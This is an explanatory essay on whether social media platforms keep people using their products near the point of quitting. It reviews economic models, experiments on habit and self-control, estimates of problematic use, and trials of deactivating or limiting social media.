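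In this model, a platform with perfect knowledge can take the whole benefit to viewers through adverts. It wants that benefit to be as large as possible, so it provides the content viewers would choose for themselves. A platform without perfect knowledge provides worse content but can't take all the benefit. The measured sensitivity to adverts gives little reason to think that Facebook has reached the limit for most of its users.

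### Leaving a margin

A platform that is unsure how much a user will tolerate also has a reason to stop before the edge, because going too far loses much more use than stopping early. In the first example, p = 3/4 gives a session of eight items and p = 5/6 gives ten, but if the platform has slightly misjudged the user, 5/6 could give none. If it thinks the chance of getting none is more than one in five, it expects more use at 3/4, where the user has a utility of 2. Better predictions would let it set p closer to 5/6.

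*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents software that could help with such predictions. The paper uses data on viewers to simulate their behaviour, and finds that fatigue comes mainly from seeing similar content. It is mostly about reducing addiction, but it suggests that, for adults, companies could use the simulator to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout". This is very close to tuning use to just below the point of aversion, though it is a proposal and not evidence that any company does so.

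*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) applies a similar idea to arguments between users. In its model, a platform gains most when there is enough disagreement to keep people posting, but not so much that users leave in large numbers or regulators step in. The model assumes that lasting disagreement increases engagement, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

### Teaching the algorithm what you want

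People can also change what a platform shows them by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the idea of two selves to cover this. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the person continues. The platform learns from what people start.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose that a calm recommendation is worth 5 to this person and the singer is worth 4, but the person listens to the singer for twice as long. If most other listeners also make the singer the more profitable choice, the platform will recommend the singer by default. Refusing the recommendation costs the listener 4 now and gains 1 each time the platform plays calm music instead.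 The listener therefore needs to look ahead far enough to count the later gains. The required horizon is:

value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Here the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 − 4) = 5 recommendations. Someone who looks further ahead than that can teach the platform to play calm music, while anyone less far-sighted accepts the singer each time, and the platform keeps recommending the songs that keep them listening longest.

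A button for signalling lack of interest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. With that effort set at 0.5, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can send the signal without always giving up the music. Shirali assumes that people know what is good for them and that the platform understands how they behave. The result therefore shows how a button like X's "not interested" could help, but not how many people look far enough ahead to use it.

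### Rivals and the cost of leaving

Competition improves what people can get elsewhere, which is W in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. If a better rival raises W from 1 to 1.5 in the first example, the longest session the platform can get falls from 10 items to about 6.7. The user is still at the edge of leaving, but is better off because the platform has to match a better alternative. People close to leaving are therefore not always badly off, since someone with two excellent services to choose from may be almost indifferent between them.

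Rivals can also make a platform worse. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example in which Instagram's competitors start offering more addictive content. Each day someone spends away from Instagram then halves the chance they will open it the next day. Instagram's best response is to make its own content more addictive, so that people don't stay away long enough to form a habit elsewhere.

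Competition helps less when people would lose a lot by leaving. *The Web economy* (2011) points out that people may stay with a worse service if they would lose too much by switching to a better one. Suppose the person in the first example would lose touch with friends by leaving, a loss worth 3 per visit. The platform can make its content more moreish until utility falls to −3, which happens at p = 8/9 with a session of 13 items. The person would be better off if they and their friends had never joined, but still loses less by staying than by leaving without them.

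This is the idea behind "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for the way platforms get worse over time. As *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) summarises his argument, a platform first treats its users well, then takes value from them to attract and lock in business partners, such as advertisers or sellers. Finally, it takes value from the partners until little remains for them either.

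Switching costs might explain why these stages come in this order. A new platform has to be good because its users have few friends, followers or photographs there to lose. As they build these up, the platform can give them a worse service without driving them out. The same applies to a business that comes to depend on the platform for customers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model the platform approaches a fixed user limit, whereas in Doctorow's account the limit rises because people have more to lose each year.

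*Making Software Meaningful* adds that the service can change while its buttons stay the same. For example, someone might follow a friend to see the friend's posts, and keep doing so after the platform starts filling the feed with strangers' posts. People who still expect the old service may be slow to notice that the new one isn't worth their time.

Doctorow's argument is less precise than the formal models because it doesn't specify how bad a service can become before people leave. A decline in quality could also have other causes, such as creators learning to exploit the ranking. The argument also depends on switching being difficult, which varies between products. A viewer can cancel one streaming service and join another in a few minutes, whereas moving a group of friends to a new social network requires most of them to agree. In the model in *Platform Competition with User-Generated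 Content* (2025), people who care most about how many others are on a platform tend to choose the larger one, while the rest tend to choose the one with better content. The larger platform can therefore keep many users even if its content is worse.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents could do much of the work of moving from one service to another, such as transferring data and testing that everything works. If so, people would leave sooner when a service got worse, and its owner couldn't push them as far as before. But people who switched would still leave behind any friends who refused to move and any personal data the old service wouldn't export.

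## How much use is compulsive?

In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31 per cent of the time they spent on popular phone apps. Surveys instead estimate the share of users who have a problem, and their results range from almost none to most, mainly because researchers define the problem so differently.

### Habit, self-control and addiction

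Someone who opens Instagram with their coffee every morning has a habit: past use makes future use more likely. If they meant to stop at eight and are still scrolling at half past, they also have a self-control problem, because they are using the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Researchers call use problematic when a person reports serious harm to their sleep, work or relationships, usually along with difficulty controlling their use. Clinical addiction is a diagnosis that a professional makes using agreed criteria. Use becomes compulsive when it continues against the person's own considered wishes. A habit alone isn't compulsive, since the person may be glad of it, and compulsive use can fall far short of a clinical disorder.

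There are no agreed criteria for compulsive social media use. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, lists gaming disorder. Neither manual includes an addiction to social media. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), says that clinicians therefore cannot formally diagnose one.

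Researchers fill the gap with questionnaires adapted from substance addiction. The most widely used is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, list the six criteria it borrows:

- salience: social media occupies much of the person's thoughts
- mood modification: they use it to change how they feel
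- tolerance: they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't use it
- conflict: it damages their work, studies or relationships
- relapse: they try to cut down and fail

Some criteria for addiction fit social media poorly. A person who often thinks about their friends, cheers up when those friends write and feels low when they can't reach them could score on salience, mood modification and withdrawal without having anything wrong with them.

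### Separating habit from lack of control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured behaviour, which avoided the problem of relying on symptoms. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these in total.

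To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants to cut down for three weeks. They offered $50 for each hour cut from average daily use, or $2.50 for every hour given up. Almost anyone might use their phone less for money, so the test of habit is how much they use it after the payments stop. Without a habit, use should return to normal immediately.

| Three-week period | Difference from people without the offer |
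| --- | --- |
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 minutes a day |
| During the payments | −56 minutes a day |
| Just after the payments | −19 minutes a day |
| The following three weeks | −12 minutes a day |

The reduction in use outlasted the payments, which is the evidence of habit. People who plan around their habits should also start cutting down before the payments begin, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants hardly did so. Their use fell only slightly before the payments, and most of that drop came soon after the announcement rather than in the run-up to the payments. Yet in surveys they correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the money. They seem to have understood their habits but not taken them into account when deciding how much to use the products.

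To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a separately chosen 60 per cent of participants set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and depending on the version, the user could get more time at once, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Participants weren't paid to set limits, so a person who always used their phone as much as they planned had no reason to set one. But 89 per cent set limits tight enough to cut into their usual use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

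The figure of 31 per cent comes from combining the two results. In the first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues assume that this is all the use that lack of self-control causes directly. Using less also weakens the habit. From the way the effect of the payments faded, they estimate that cutting one minute a day for three weeks lowers use by 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, about 0.49 in total. That further reduction weakens the habit again, so the long-run effect is:

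24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31 per cent of 153. The experiment measured an effect of 16 per cent, which would roughly double in the long run if the habit model is right, so about half of the 31 per cent is a projection. One result doesn't fit that model. If the limits were weakening people's habits, the reduction should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded.

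Other uncertainties could make the estimate too high or too low. Roughly half the time the limits freed went to other apps on the same phone. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, and think that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. But many people could override their limits, so the limits probably didn't remove every lapse of self-control. Adjusting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the estimate. Short videos have spread across the platforms since 2020, which Allcott and colleagues think may have changed how much use is addictive.

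Individuals differ widely from the average. By the brief's estimate, lack of self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. TikTok may affect people just as unevenly. A study by Uttara Ananthakrishnan and Saharsh Agarwal, as described by the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, found that taking up TikTok changed overall screen time and sleep, mainly among the heaviest users.

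For most people, the pull of these products seems to be weak but frequent. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level participants would choose in advance. Few people would expect such a small charge to cure a cigarette addiction. But even a weak pull can take up a lot of time if it operates every day.

It is harder to say how close this brings anyone to quitting. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person is on the point of quitting when the time lost to unwanted items cancels the gain from the wanted ones. This happens when half the session is unwanted if wanted items are worth twice as much as the alternative use of the time, but at 31 per cent if they are worth only 1.45 times as much. The same amount of compulsive use could therefore leave one person well satisfied and another about to delete the app. Most participants thought their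 phone made their life better, and 19 per cent thought it made their life worse. This suggests that most were not on the point of quitting, although people use phones for much besides social media.

### From 3 per cent to one in eight

Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 for *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, and compared their answers with records of what they did on the site. They classed users as problematic if they reported both serious harm and a lack of control. Losing sleep "very often" because of Facebook, or saying that it hurt their relationships "very much", counted as serious harm. Lack of control meant feeling very little or no control over their time on the site, or being very concerned about missing posts. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, the researchers estimated that 3.1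 per cent met both conditions.

They call this an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms, but compulsive use could be more common than this. Someone who "sometimes" loses sleep and has "a little control" would not be counted, although they may well be using Facebook against their own wishes.

The problematic users spent 21.6 per cent more time on Facebook than similar people and made a larger share of their visits late at night. They spent a smaller proportion of their time in the feed and sent more messages per hour. They were also 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks. The survey reached only active users, so everyone who had deactivated had since come back. The problematic users rated their time on Facebook as 9 per cent more valuable than others did.

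A later internal study found problematic use among 12.5 per cent of users, or more than 360 million people, four times as many as the earlier estimate. The rate was estimated at about 10 per cent in the United States and about 25 per cent in India and the Philippines. These figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*.

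Meta's head of research replied in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that problematic use is not addiction. She wrote that the second study found more problematic use because it used a deliberately wider definition and also asked whether people felt guilty about their use. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of notes on the study, adds that some questions presumed a difficulty, such as how often people found it hard to manage their time on Facebook. The notes also advise caution in comparing countries, because the researchers had done little to check how people in most countries understood the questions.

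This explains much of the gap but doesn't make the smaller number right. Even if guilt about one's own use is a poor sign of illness, it is a fair sign that one doesn't endorse that use. The argument has since reached the courts. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports that a former Facebook safety executive testified that Meta's definition of problematic use is deficient.

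Academic estimates vary even more. *Social media addiction*, a paper on personality and mental distress, cites a meta-analysis in which estimates ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. The averages were 5, 13 or 25 per cent, depending on how strict the criteria were. Such figures often appear without their criteria. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction*, for example, puts the overall share of addicted users at about 24 per cent, close to the average under the loosest criteria.

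A researcher could report a very high or a fairly low rate of addiction from the same answers, depending on how many signs a person needs to count as addicted. At the start of the limits experiment, 84 per cent of participants said that they often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as using their phone to relax before sleep, and 41 per cent said the same of more severe signs, such as trying and failing to cut down. But on average, each severe sign applied to only 11 per cent of participants.

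### Younger users

Much of the public concern is about teenagers. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 American states accused Meta of covering up research on teenage addiction to Instagram (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Cheng and colleagues found that problematic use was most common among teenagers and young adults, and that people under 25 were almost twice as likely to report it as older users. However, their survey covered only Facebook, and the average age of their sample was 44.5.

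The experiment with payments and limits included nobody under 18, though its main results were similar for participants under 30. Allcott and colleagues think that younger people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own lapses. Time limits would be a poor test of this, because an adult who sets a limit is acting on a settled view of how much use is good for them, which a 13-year-old may not have yet. Low demand for limits among teenagers could mean either that they have no self-control problem or that they don't recognise one.

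Among the 526 university students in *Social media and functional deterioration*, 56.7 per cent wanted to reduce only the time they spent on social media and another 32.5 per cent wanted to reduce both the time and the number of networks they used. This suggests that many of them use social media more than they would like, but a wish shared by nearly nine in ten students can't be used to identify a disorder.

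### Is addiction the right word?

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) argue that most heavy users have a habit and mistake it for an addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises their survey of 380 American Instagram users. Eighteen per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be 1 or 4 per cent.

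The gap also doesn't show that the other 16 per cent were mistaken about themselves. Someone who says in a survey that they are addicted to Instagram may only mean that they use it more than they want to. They could well be right in that everyday sense, even if they have no withdrawal symptoms.

Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage encourages people to use the word "addiction". They found 4,383 American news articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". The comparison is rough, since journalists can describe a habit in many other ways. Online health advice has a similar slant. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* examined 23 leading websites on the subject. Nine mentioned that experts dispute the label, and five mentioned that the DSM does not list it. Nine explained how professionals diagnose the condition, although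 no official criteria exist.

The addiction label may itself do some harm. In a second study, Anderson and Wood asked some of 824 Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction. They then felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the app more. Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* goes further, but the study measured how people felt after a prompt, and doesn't show that the label makes anyone use Instagram more.

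Two psychologists quoted by Science Media Centre Spain add caveats. Natalia Martín-María notes that the survey's participants were 44 years old on average and recommends repeating it with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón agrees that a habit is not an addiction, but reports very serious cases in clinics, including children who are failing at school. She says patients rarely come because of Instagram itself, but usually because of another problem, such as anxiety or depression, and the excessive use emerges later.

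Gunschera and colleagues tested the label without relying on symptoms. In one influential theory, addicts increasingly want a drug without liking it any better. Addicts also tend to keep pursuing a drug after it has stopped being pleasant. The researchers measured wanting by how readily people chose to exert effort for time on an app.

In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked for time on TikTok in one session and on Netflix in another. They wanted the two about equally but liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok, as the theory predicts, but for a different reason. The second experiment compared 122 people who felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. Those who felt addicted wanted it no more than the others, but they liked it more and lost more of that enjoyment when the researchers removed the colour and sound. Scores on the Bergen scale did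 not predict any of the three signs of addiction in either experiment.

These results count against treating TikTok as a kind of drug, but not decisively. The researchers grade the evidence for equal wanting as only "anecdotal", both between the two apps and between the two groups. Netflix is also an odd comparison, since autoplay lengthens sessions there too. And participants overall were just as willing to work for the grey, silent TikTok as for the normal one. If people who don't feel addicted behave this way, either the method misses changes in how much people want something, or persisting with a dull feed is not unique to addicts.

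The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because a person can reject the comparison with drugs and still think that companies make their apps difficult to put down. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson himself tells readers who find their use hard to control not to feel bad, because "It's designed that way".

### Regret after half an hour

Addiction scales cover weeks or months of use, but people can also regret a single session. Alexis Hiniker, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, coined the term "30-Minute Ick Factor" for the common experience of meaning to check social media briefly, then discovering that half an hour has gone and feeling disgusted and disappointed with oneself. *Why social media makes people unhappy and simple ways to fix it*, an interview with one of her students, describes this experience for social media in general. Thirty minutes is a typical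 example, not a measured threshold.

The interview attributes the experience to dissociation more than addiction. People dissociate in everyday life when they become so absorbed in something, such as a good book or a long drive, that they lose track of time and their surroundings. NDNR's *Does Social Media Induce a 'Dissociative State?* (2022) reports that University of Washington researchers watched people use a Twitter-like app and found that some spaced out while scrolling. Amanda Baughan, who led the study, thinks people feel a lot of shame about their use, according to a statement quoted in FOX6's *People enter 'dissociative state' when using social media, researchers say*.

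If this explanation is right, people can pass the point at which they would have wanted to stop without noticing it, and feel the aversion only when they look up. Infinite scroll and autoplay would then lengthen a session by delaying that moment, even if the content got no better. The company's records would contain half an hour of steady viewing with no sign of annoyance, because the regret came after the app had closed.

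Such regret doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to quitting. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, more than a third of participants said they often or always used their phone longer than they intended, and nearly as many often told themselves "just a few more minutes". The participants still averaged more than two and a half hours a day on the six apps.

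## Are people better off when they stop?

In most randomised experiments, people who give up social media for a few weeks feel slightly happier and less depressed, on average, than people who carry on. Researchers express these gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Paying people to leave

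The best-known early experiment took place in 2018. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) describes how economists led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American users shortly before the midterm elections. Those who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported greater life satisfaction, more time with family and less polarised political views. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, but most of them went back to Facebook afterwards.

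Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then worked with Meta on a far larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The results therefore measure the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

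Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. A person at the 50th percentile would rise to the 52.4th after leaving Facebook, or the 51.6th after leaving Instagram. On the original questions, the average change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Leaving Facebook improved well-being about a fifth as much as psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve it by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result is less certain because it was not statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

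Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram may have benefited most. They improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. Heavy users did not clearly gain more than light users, which is surprising if the harm comes from time spent.

The effects may be small partly because people mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less per day but reduced their total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram filled all of the time with other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with the apps that replaced them, such as TikTok and YouTube, and is only weak evidence about what happens when people use their phones less.

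### Who takes the money

Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Everyone who took part was willing to deactivate for $25 a week, which left out the people who would have missed the platform most and probably some who felt unable to stop. Their results could have been better or worse than the participants' results.

Participants also knew what they were giving up, so those who spent six weeks off Facebook may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. The comparison group deactivated for a short time too, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The extra $125 may also have cheered people up a little.

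The election also complicates the findings, because the comparison group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before or after it, and leaving either platform prevented more than half of that drop. However, politically active people did not clearly benefit more than others, so there is no good evidence that political posts were the cause. Several of the paper's authors worked for Meta, but the academic authors took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text.

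### Blocking the internet on phones

A broader restriction seems to help more. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 people who agreed to install software to block their phone's internet access for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. A random group started at once, while the others waited two weeks and served as the comparison. In the first group, daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161.

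That group's well-being rose by 0.46 standard deviations and its mental health by 0.57. The two studies use different units, so this effect isn't directly comparable with the Facebook study's, although it looks roughly eight times as large. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by how much individual changes varied, whereas the Facebook study divided it by how much people's scores varied. If scores vary by 10 points between people and changes vary by 5, a gain of 2 points is 0.4 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second.

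Text messages that asked people to rate their mood from 1 to 10 allow a fairer comparison. During the first two weeks, people with the block averaged 6.62 and people without it averaged 6.02. That difference of 0.33 standard deviations would move the middle person to about the 63rd percentile, and it is still several times larger than the effect found for Facebook.

The paper also reports that 91 per cent of participants improved in at least one of well-being, mental health and attention, which is not far above the rate expected by chance. If three unrelated scores rose or fell at random, 87.5 per cent of people would improve on at least one. The actual chance rate would be somewhat lower, since well-being and mental health tend to move together.

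Most participants found the block hard to keep, and only 119 of the 467 had it running for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main results include those who didn't, which would tend to make the effect look smaller. But a third of participants dropped out before the final survey, and they had worse mental health to begin with. Everyone had volunteered to lose mobile internet, so many presumably already wanted to use their phones less.

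The block also removed email, news, games and shopping, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from losing feeds. Participants spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being outdoors. This may plausibly explain why the two studies differ, because someone who loses only Instagram can open TikTok instead, while someone whose phone has no internet has to find something else to do.

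### Asking people to cut down

Asking people to use social media less has achieved very little in recent trials. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada. The first three had 644 participants under 30, who averaged nearly three hours a day on social media. Most of the groups with a limit were asked to use their main apps for no more than 30 minutes a day for three weeks, but they cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes.

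*For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four experiments, none of which found an improvement in well-being. Only 10 per cent of the 346 people with limits who provided later data stayed under 30 minutes for even one week. The researchers then tested a one-hour limit with daily reminders in a study of another 229 people, and only two of those told to cut back met it every day. Asking young adults to use social media less doesn't work for most of them, but so few complied that the effect of using much less remains unknown.

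The Carleton team was trying to repeat a 2018 experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues, in which students who limited three apps to ten minutes each per day became less lonely. Those students had started from only about an hour a day, so they had less to give up. People who are already unhappy may also have more reason to keep to a limit and more to gain from it. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* covers a three-week trial with 219 distressed young people. Those limited to an hour a day cut their use by half, or 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely.

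### Combining the trials

Reviews that pool many trials mostly find larger benefits than the 2020 experiment did. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles with 5,544 participants and found an average gain in well-being of 0.17 standard deviations, which would take the middle person to about the 57th percentile. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint covering 35 studies and 7,160 people, reports improvements of 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being, though results varied greatly between studies.

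Other reviews are less encouraging. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies of giving up social media completely, with 4,674 participants in total, and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. An earlier review by Christopher Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088 across 27 studies, with a margin of error that just included zero. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* disputes Ferguson's conclusions and points out that he merged outcomes as different as loneliness and satisfaction into one number.

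Much of the disagreement probably comes from small trials, which give erratic results, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, with a weighted average of 0.11, and the lowest and highest each came from a study of about 150 people. The 2020 experiments had 31,282 people in their final surveys, over four times as many as all 35 studies in the 2026 review, so the benefit of leaving one platform for a few weeks is probably nearer 0.05 than 0.2. Giving up every platform at once could well do more, because it leaves fewer substitutes.

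Hardly any trial lasts long enough to show what happens after a year. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) summarises survey data on 2,358 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media several times a day and had depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Of those who had cut down to once a day or less after one year, 57 per cent no longer had all four problems after two years, compared with 49 per cent of those who kept up their use. Nobody assigned these people to cut down, though, and some may have done so because they were already recovering.

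### Teenagers

Very little experimental evidence covers minors. Every study in Burnell and colleagues' review used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review commissioned by a British charity, calls many proposed ways to help young people "unevenly evidenced".

The first large trial is only now starting. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* describes a plan to study 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will have an app that caps their social media use for six weeks. The researchers will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying. They had not begun recruiting when they registered the trial in July 2026 (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*, 2026).

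*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a smaller study, tested prompts that appear when a teenager tries to open a social media app. The prompts could reduce daily use by more than a third, largely because teenagers changed their minds before the app opened. Their well-being did not decline, which suggests they lost little they cared about but doesn't show that they gained anything.

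Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a month-long pilot with 13- to 17-year-olds. It tested a 15-minute daily limit, an overnight curfew and the complete removal of apps, according to DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026). ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that, across the 309 households, some teenagers in each of the three groups slept and concentrated better. The study was qualitative, so it records what families noticed but doesn't measure how much of the change the restrictions caused.

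### The price of leaving

People ask for a good deal of money to leave Facebook, though they should be willing to do it for nothing if leaving makes them slightly happier. Goodman and colleagues estimate that the average user gets a benefit worth about $3.40 a day from Facebook and $2.10 from Instagram. The Facebook figure comes to $1,241 a year, close to the roughly $1,300 they cite for the median user in the 2018 experiment.

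People may get something from Facebook that questions about mood don't measure. A person may be glad to hear about a cousin's wedding or a neighbourhood meeting, yet feel no happier over the month. If so, the payments people demand to give up Facebook are reasonable, and the happiness surveys are too narrow.

The payments could also overstate what the product is worth. People tend to ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. And someone who struggles to control their use may ask for a large sum because stopping is hard, even if they would prefer to have stopped.

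These studies may also measure the wrong choice. They estimate how much one person would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays, so part of the price may be compensation for being left out.

### The collective trap

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked each student for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their own account for four weeks while others kept theirs. They then asked about a plan in which the other students at the university would deactivate too. Students could ask for money to accept the plan or offer to pay for it to happen. The researchers attached real payments to the choices to encourage honest answers.

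On average, students wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The same product can have a positive value by the usual measure, which is based on leaving alone, and a negative value when the alternative is a campus without it.

If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average answers imply:

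| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

The last row comes from subtracting the payment for leaving on one's own, so for TikTok it is −28 − 59 = −87. A student in this position keeps using TikTok because being the only one without it would be even worse. Each user also makes leaving harder for the others, which is why Bursztyn and colleagues call the result a trap. In the published version, they describe active users who would prefer the platform not to exist.

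The second set of answers is less trustworthy than the first. A student can easily imagine deactivating one account for a month, and might really have to do it. Getting a whole campus off TikTok is far less likely, and a student who doubts that it will happen can promise to pay $28 with little risk of having to pay it. Some students may also have used the question to express disapproval of TikTok. Real payments only partly solve this, because they encourage honest answers only to the extent that students believe the plan could go ahead.

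It is also unclear what students thought would replace TikTok. Goodman and colleagues cite later work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which other social apps became more valuable when everyone lost TikTok than when only one person did. Students who wanted TikTok gone may therefore have imagined their friends together on Instagram rather than a campus without social media. Older adults who use Facebook to follow distant relatives may feel differently from students, whose social lives depend on the people around them.

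Some independent evidence supports the idea that a whole community's use matters. Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered dates to compare colleges. Allcott and colleagues report that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college, which is about 40 per cent larger than the improvement individuals gained by leaving in 2020. Facebook's arrival at a college affects the students who don't join as well as those who do. However, the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed and served a much younger population, so the difference may have nothing to do with a trap.

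The trap is also hard to reconcile with the deactivation trials. If being the only one to leave costs a student $59, people who leave alone should feel worse, yet in the trials they felt slightly better. Perhaps they missed news and invitations without becoming unhappy. They may also have overestimated how much they would miss. The 2026 review found that restricting social media reduced a combined measure of fear of missing out and anxiety about being without a phone by 0.14 standard deviations. But people who leave for a few weeks in an experiment have a good excuse for being absent and know when they can return, so leaving for good may be lonelier.

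### Staying after the value has gone

Fear of missing out shifts the point of aversion. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person quits when the visits are worth less than nothing. The TikTok figures suggest that the average student was already $28 a month past that point and would still have needed to be paid $59 to leave.

A company can therefore get the same increase in retention by improving its product or by making people miss out on more without it. If a class starts arranging its parties on Instagram, students who dislike the app will check it more often, and whichever feature encouraged the class to do so may look like an improvement in the company's experiments. This social pressure is much weaker for products that people use alone. Nobody misses a party by deleting a puzzle game, so its maker has to pay closer attention to what annoys each player.

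## Did companies intend it?

Meta, TikTok and YouTube set out to increase the time people spent on their products, and staff at Meta and TikTok knew that some people were using them compulsively. The best-known internal documents don't show any of these companies trying to keep use just below the level that would make people quit.

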